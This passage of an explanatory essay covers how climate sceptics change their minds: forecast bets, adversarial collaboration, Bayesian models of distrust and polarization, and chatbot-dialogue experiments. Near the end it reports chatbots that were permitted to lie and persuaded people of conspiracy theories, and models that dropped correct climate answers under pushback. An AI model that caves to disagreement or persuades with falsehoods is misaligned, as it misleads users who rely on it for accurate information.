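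This version used the UAH satellite record. Each month counted for whichever of two forecasts was closer, either no change or warming of 0.3 °C per decade. Armstrong attributed the second forecast to the IPCC, which had projected about 0.2. If the air had warmed at exactly 0.2 °C per decade, after ten years it would have been only 0.05 °C above the midpoint between the two forecasts. Ordinary monthly swings are bigger than that, so many months would have counted for "no change" even though the IPCC was right. In the first year the two forecasts were never more than 0.03 °C apart, yet those months counted as much as later ones.

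By early 2021 the satellite record showed warming of more than 0.3 °C per decade since 2007, faster than either forecast. Armstrong's method still put the "no change" forecast slightly ahead. Comparing the trend over the whole period with the two forecasts would have been simpler and much fairer.

**Gosselin lost his bet but kept his view.** He paid what he owed on the decade to 2020, then bet that the next decade would be cooler. The first six years of that decade are nearly over, and all of them belong to the very warm run that began in 2015. The earlier decade included four years from before that run, 2011 to 2014. On surface temperatures, Gosselin can win only if the four years from 2027 are much colder than any recent year.

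It can be reasonable to keep a view after losing one bet. Someone who bets at even odds may have thought their view only slightly more likely than not, or may have been so sure of it that one loss leaves them fairly sure. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise as the population grew. The prices fell by half and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, but he went on defending his warnings about overpopulation. If a bet is meant to change minds, the two sides should agree on what the loser will concede as well as what they will pay, for example "I will write on my blog that the sun is not controlling the temperature as I said it was."

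Even then, the concession can cover only what the bet tested. All the bets in the table were about whether the planet would get warmer. They can embarrass someone who predicted cooling, as Mashnich and Bashkirtsev did, but a lukewarmer could have made money on most of them, and so could someone who thinks a natural process is causing the warming and will continue. A bet on claim 2 would have to use a fingerprint, such as the cooling of the upper stratosphere.

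### Designing the test with an opponent

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a study together, agree beforehand on what each result would mean, and publish it jointly. They often ask a neutral colleague to referee. This suits questions too complicated for a bet, because the two sides can argue about the method while neither knows which answer the method will support.

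The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea and tried it on his own work. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023. They suspected that the questions in the 2010 study could measure degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. If so, Killingsworth's data should also show happiness levelling off, but only among the least happy people. In his data, happiness did stop rising at about $100,000 for roughly the least happy fifth, and it kept rising with income for everyone else.

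Each had been partly right, and the joint study identified the auxiliary assumption that had misled Kahneman. Neither could easily dismiss the result, since both had helped design the test.

Berkeley Earth came close to this. The team included Curry, who had doubts about the IPCC's conclusions, and used Watts's survey, but Watts only advised on stations. He had no part in choosing the 60-year period that he later objected to. If he and Muller had written the plan for the station paper together, they would probably have argued about the period in March, when it could still have been changed. They could also have settled whether to wait for peer review. Curry thought the station paper needed further analysis before the team submitted it, and a co-author with Watts's doubts would have had good reason to insist on that.

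## What has changed sceptics' minds, and why the same evidence can push people apart

The invented sceptic in the Bayesian example raised her probability from 0.2 to 0.83 when she learned that the stratosphere had cooled. But she learned this from scientists' reports, and a report of cooling is weaker evidence than the cooling itself, because the scientists might have reported it even if it hadn't happened.

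Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that climate scientists would report stratospheric cooling whether or not it had happened. If people caused the warming, she should expect the report with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. If the sun caused it, she should expect the report with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 1.9, so the report raises her probability that people caused the warming only to 0.32.

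| Chance that scientists would report cooling regardless | Her belief in human-caused warming after the report | Her distrust after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

The last column shows the probability she now gives to the scientists saying the same thing regardless. It rises because she thought cooling unlikely, so the report looks to her like something that people with a theory to defend would say. Someone who also began with a distrust of 0.5, but was already 95 per cent sure of human-caused warming, would end with a distrust of only 0.52. The two trusted scientists equally before the report and now disagree about them, although neither has reasoned badly.

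More reports from the same people would hardly persuade her. If she thinks there is an even chance that they would announce every fingerprint whatever the data showed, no number of fingerprints can raise her probability above one in three. A report from someone she does trust would raise it to 0.83, and her distrust of the others would fall back to 0.5, because honest scientists would have reported cooling too. Some sceptics trust John Christy in this way, and he confirmed that the data in Koonin's stratosphere graph were wrong.

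Knowing a climate scientist personally seems to change sceptics' minds less than one might hope. *Coping with an antagonistic climate* describes interviews with climate researchers, most of whom had met people who rejected climate change, sometimes in their own families. When the researchers defended their colleagues' honesty, relatives often answered, "well, I don't mean you." These relatives trust the scientist they know but still distrust the others, whose results the scientist was defending.

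### Cook and Lewandowsky's model

Distrust of this kind can make a report worthless as evidence, but it can't make the report count against the claim. That happens only if the sceptic thinks the report is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Cook (2016), in *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, describes an experiment conducted with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky in which some Americans seemed to reason this way.

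In early 2013, 325 Americans and 400 Australians took part in an online survey. Some read a short text, with a graphic, explaining that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Everyone answered questions about free markets, climate scientists and the causes of warming. People who had read the text estimated the level of agreement at 91 per cent on average, compared with 57 per cent among those who had not.

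Telling people that scientists agree about human-caused warming made them more likely, on average, to accept human-caused warming themselves. In Australia, acceptance rose most among the strongest supporters of free markets. In the United States, the effect shrank as support for free markets grew, and the strongest supporters became less likely to accept human-caused warming. They accepted that scientists agreed but became less inclined to believe them.

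To explain this, Cook and Lewandowsky used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one claim to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Arrows lead from a person's worldview, measured by support for free markets, to their belief in human-caused warming and their trust in climate scientists. Arrows also lead from belief and trust to the reported consensus, because how strongly people expect scientists to agree depends on whether they think human-caused warming is real and whether they think the scientists are honest. They then used a computer to find the probabilities that best fitted the survey answers.

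| If warming is… | and climate scientists are… | probability of a consensus, US | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| human-caused | trusted | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| human-caused | not trusted | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| not human-caused | trusted | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| not human-caused | not trusted | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Consider an American with the greatest possible support for free markets. Before hearing of the consensus, this person gives human-caused warming a probability of 0.18 and trusts climate scientists with probability 0.28. The probability of a consensus is then

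- 0.28 × 0.77 + 0.72 × 0.04 ≈ 0.24 if warming is human-caused, and
- 0.28 × 0.01 + 0.72 × 0.84 ≈ 0.61 if it is not.

The likelihood ratio is about 0.4, so news of the consensus lowers the person's belief in human-caused warming from 0.18 to 0.08. Their trust also falls, from 0.28 to 0.07. With the same table, an American who doesn't support free markets starts at 0.99 and becomes more certain. Belief rises from 0.05 to 0.16 in the equivalent Australian supporter of free markets.

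These figures come from the very end of the free-market scale, where the curve extends beyond the range covering 95 per cent of participants. They illustrate how the model works and don't describe an actual group of survey participants.

Cook and Lewandowsky attribute the fall in the American's belief mainly to the 0.84, which they take to mean that distrustful people expect scientists to manufacture a consensus. But the 0.84 can't produce the fall by itself. If we replace only that number with the Australian 0.48, the American's belief still falls, to 0.13. If we keep the 0.84 and replace the 0.04 with the Australian 0.94, it rises to 0.24. So the fall depends on the 0.04, the strange assumption that distrusted scientists would hardly ever agree on human-caused warming if it were real. Few people accept human-caused warming and also distrust climate scientists, so the survey answers contain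 little information about the 0.04.

The model also has a testable consequence. Anyone whose belief falls from 0.18 to 0.08 on hearing that scientists agree must, by the same probabilities, raise it to about 0.30 on hearing that they don't agree. It is hard to imagine a free-market sceptic reacting like that. If real free-market sceptics lower their belief when scientists agree but don't raise it when scientists disagree, they aren't following Bayes' theorem, and this model doesn't explain them. The experiment can't test this because none of its groups read that scientists disagreed.

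### How often does evidence backfire?

There is some doubt about whether the backfire happened. The statistical case for it rests on a difference between the two countries in how the message's effect varied with worldview. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance for acceptance of human-caused warming (p = 0.060) and narrowly met it for the share of warming, sea level rise and extreme weather that people attributed to human activity (p = 0.042). Only some of the 325 Americans had read the message, and only a small share of those strongly supported free markets. Cook and Lewandowsky themselves mention an American experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues in which conservatives moved further towards the scientific consensus than liberals did.

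Larger experiments have mostly found small movements towards the evidence. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* describes one in which researchers randomly gave each of 1,000 sceptics either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or one of two control articles, and analysed 935 responses. The climate articles moved an overall index of attitudes 0.072 standard deviations towards concern. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would take a sceptic from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile. Most of the change came from beliefs about how urgent the problem is, which moved 0.23 standard deviations, or to about the 59th percentile. Urgency relates more to claims 3 and 4 than to the cause of the warming.

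An average gain can hide a loss among a few people, so these results don't rule out a backfire at the far end of the political scale. But that possibility is a poor reason to withhold evidence from sceptics, most of whom seem to move slightly towards it or keep their existing views.

### Bias, or trust in different sources?

Psychologists often explain resistance to climate evidence by *motivated reasoning*, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want. They seek out facts that suit them, find those facts more convincing, and look harder for faults in the rest. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue that the evidence for this in the climate dispute could equally come from people who simply want to be right but trust different sources.

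The invented sceptic shows why bias is hard to distinguish from reasonable doubt. Her distrust rose from 0.5 to 0.81 when she heard something she thought unlikely, although she had no wish to reach any particular conclusion. Cook and Lewandowsky cite research by the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people's view of a scientist's expertise depended on whether the scientist's position suited their own outlook. That may be bias, but it may also be the same reasoning that would lead most of us to trust a thermometer less if it read 40 °C in a snowstorm.

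Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that two people with opposing views can both become more certain of them after seeing the same data without breaking the rules of probability. If the two are weighing one claim against one rival, and agree on how probable the evidence is under each, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions only if they differ about something else that affects what the evidence means. In a 1975 experiment that Jern and colleagues' theory can explain, Christians read a story that undermined their faith, and the strongest believers became more certain. If they expected people to spread false attacks on Christianity, they should have expected to see such a story.

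People can end up further apart even when evidence moves them in the same direction. Suppose one sceptic gives human-caused warming a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.2, and both fully trust the report that the stratosphere has cooled. The first sceptic's probability rises to 0.16 and the second's to 0.83. The gap grows from 0.19 to 0.67, although both saw the same evidence and gave it the same weight. A widening gap in opinion polls therefore does not by itself show that anybody is biased.

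To test for bias, researchers have to change what people want to believe while keeping the evidence the same. Campbell and Kay's experiment comes close to this. Republicans were more willing to accept human-caused warming after a speech for green technology than after one for restricting emissions. Motive seems the more natural explanation, since the technology speech contained no evidence about what caused the warming. But that speech could also have made the whole message seem less like the work of political opponents, and so more trustworthy, which would explain the result without bias.

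Other evidence counts against the idea that people use their intelligence to defend their party. If they did, more opportunity to think should make them more partisan. In one experiment, researchers asked people what they already believed about the climate, then had them judge arguments for and against human-caused warming, sometimes under time pressure or while occupied with another task. More thinking brought people's judgements closer to their earlier beliefs, but it didn't increase the influence of party once the researchers had allowed for those beliefs. However, party loyalty may have shaped the earlier beliefs.

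Kahan takes a third position in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Bounded rationality*, that such people may be biased about the climate and still act in their own interest. What one ordinary person does is "too inconsequential to affect either the climate or climate-change policymaking", so being wrong about the climate does that person no harm, but they can suffer a great deal for disagreeing with friends and colleagues on a subject where opinions have come to signal loyalty. The same applies to someone who accepts human-caused warming because everybody at work does. This may be a good explanation of why people hold their views, but it gives nobody else a reason to share them.

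If a person states in advance what observation would change their mind and which source they would trust to report it, their response to that evidence can help distinguish distrust from bias. Ordinary distrust can't easily explain why someone rejects a finding from a source they chose.

### What people ask for and what moved them

Tracinski asked for better climate science, while the Civitas Institute's conditions were mostly about policy. The prominent people who changed their minds had encountered different kinds of evidence and argument.

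Ronald Bailey's change of mind is the closest to what Tracinski asked for. It came in 2005, the year UAH fixed its time-of-day correction and its satellite record moved closer to the surface thermometers. The timing suggests that measurements mattered to him, as does his decision to leave models out of his list for *Reason* ten years later. Data also changed Muller's mind, after he had analysed them himself. If measurements did persuade Bailey, both men had a check that the invented sceptic lacked, one that didn't depend wholly on the scientists they doubted, since sceptics ran the UAH record and Muller ran Berkeley Earth.

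Jerry Taylor, by contrast, changed his mind more because of arguments about property rights and risk than because of the science. Asking him only which temperatures would change his mind would not have revealed either argument.

Both principles and data have persuaded sceptics, depending on which claim they doubted. Taylor changed his mind mainly about claim 5, which no measurement can settle, while Bailey and Muller changed theirs about whether the planet was warming and why. All three are unusual in having studied the subject for years and being willing to announce that they had been wrong.

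Ordinary people's doubts are more varied. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked participants for their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 gave one. Only 15 per cent named the most common reservation, that climate change has natural causes. Another 10 per cent felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8 per cent worried about what climate policies would do to the economy. Evidence about the stratosphere addresses only the first of these reservations.

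That may be one reason why conversations so often fail. None of the researchers interviewed for *Coping with an antagonistic climate* could recall changing someone's mind, even in constructive conversations, and many now avoided the subject to keep the peace. Their recollections are only weak evidence that they persuaded nobody, because people rarely contact a relative months after an argument to concede.

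### Arguing with a chatbot

A chatbot can answer each person's own doubts without getting tired or straining a family relationship. Psychologists have therefore begun to test whether conversations with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change sceptics' minds.

The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes an early study in which more than 3,000 people talked with the model GPT-3. Sceptics were disappointed with the conversation but left it more supportive of the scientific consensus.

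Czarnek and colleagues tested a more specific conversation, randomly dividing participants into three groups. The first discussed their own reservation with a chatbot instructed to address it. The second chatted with it about something irrelevant, and the third did the same and then read a statement about the scientific consensus. The irrelevant chat provides a needed comparison because people who have just described a strong doubt tend to give a milder answer when asked again, even if no one has argued with them.

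The tailored conversation significantly weakened people's conviction in their own reservation, and the consensus statement did not. Both made people more favourable to climate action in general, but the conversation had a larger effect. It also substantially reduced Republicans' reservations, though by less than those of Democrats and independents. Distrust of scientists could explain why the conversation worked better, since a consensus statement gives a sceptic only the scientists' word, while an argument about the sun or the cost of a tax contains details that the sceptic can compare with what they already know.

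However, the effect faded to about 35 to 40 per cent of its original size after a month. In a similar experiment by Hornsey and colleagues, conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism, but *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that this effect had vanished within two weeks. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* calls the changes small and inconsistent. The experiments differed in several ways. For instance, Hornsey's comparison group read a press release about a climate report, so the chatbot had to outperform real climate information.

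Someone who has learned a relevant fact shouldn't drift back to their old view unless they forget the fact or hear something on the other side. Both are likely within a month. Part of the change may also never have been real. Remshard and colleagues point out that when researchers measure a belief, have a chatbot argue against it and measure it again, participants may guess what answer the researchers want. Outside such studies, people start most conversations with chatbots themselves, usually to find something out.

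Their own experiment avoided this by letting participants lead the conversation. It involved 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about the climate, so it doesn't show how sceptics would react. People who used a chatbot supplied with climate facts ranked the benefits of various green actions more accurately than people who did nothing, but not reliably more accurately than people who searched the web (p = 0.057). At least for people who want to learn, much of the benefit may come from the information rather than the chatbot.

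### Why the conversations work, and for whom

Research on conspiracy theories gives some clues about why these conversations are effective. In the experiment that inspired much of this work, a short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, so friendly attention alone was not enough.

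In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to an expert. If that holds for climate change, detailed evidence can partly make up for distrust of the person presenting it. It may not hold, because political groups are more likely to expect their members to share a view on climate change than on the moon landings. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, asked American adults to check climate claims with ChatGPT, and found that people who already accepted the scientific consensus judged the claims and the chatbot's answers more credible. But the sceptics who disliked talking to GPT-3 still changed their views, so a low credibility rating doesn't mean an answer had no effect.

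Climate researchers could borrow the design of *Just the Facts* (2026), which tests several mundane explanations of the conspiracy results. One group learns in advance that the AI will try to change their minds, which should show whether the effect depends on people not expecting it. Another receives a single tailored message, to test whether the conversation matters. A third rates its belief before explaining the reasons for it, in case explaining a belief temporarily strengthens it.

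All these experiments require people who agree to take part. Outside them, sceptics often avoid climate news altogether. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics’ engagement with climate science*, used AI to reword headlines so that sceptics expected to disagree with them less, without making the headlines less accurate. Sceptics then engaged more with the articles, and their beliefs shifted modestly towards the consensus. (This Muller is Philippe Muller, not the physicist.)

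A more serious difficulty is that chatbots can also persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The chatbot was told to argue either for or against the theory, and was allowed to lie. It substantially raised belief when it argued for the theory and lowered it substantially when it argued against. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the false persuasion. Instructing the chatbot to say only accurate things also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

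A sceptic who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot may have been persuaded by good evidence or only by a fluent argument, and the change doesn't show which. These conversations also don't seem to teach people to judge evidence better. Those in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* lowered belief in the false claims they discussed, but didn't lastingly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

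A sceptic who uses an ordinary chatbot at home may have the opposite experience from the participants in these studies. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes tests by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged correct climate answers from 15 models. Every model abandoned some of those answers, and about eight in ten of these changes came at the first sign of disagreement. Some models could be pushed into agreeing that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. Even the best models correctly judged whether evidence supported or contradicted a claim only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and a sceptic needs that judgement when checking a disconfirming observation.

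Czarnek and colleagues asked people for their reservations but, unlike Bailey, did not ask what would change their minds. A future experiment could ask half the participants to write down, before the conversation, an observation that would make them doubt their view and a source they would trust to report it. The chatbot would then have to report that source's findings accurately, even when they supported the sceptic. If people who had named an observation moved further when the evidence matched it, moved less when it didn't, and kept more of the change a month later, that would be good evidence that naming one in advance helps people change their minds for the right reasons.
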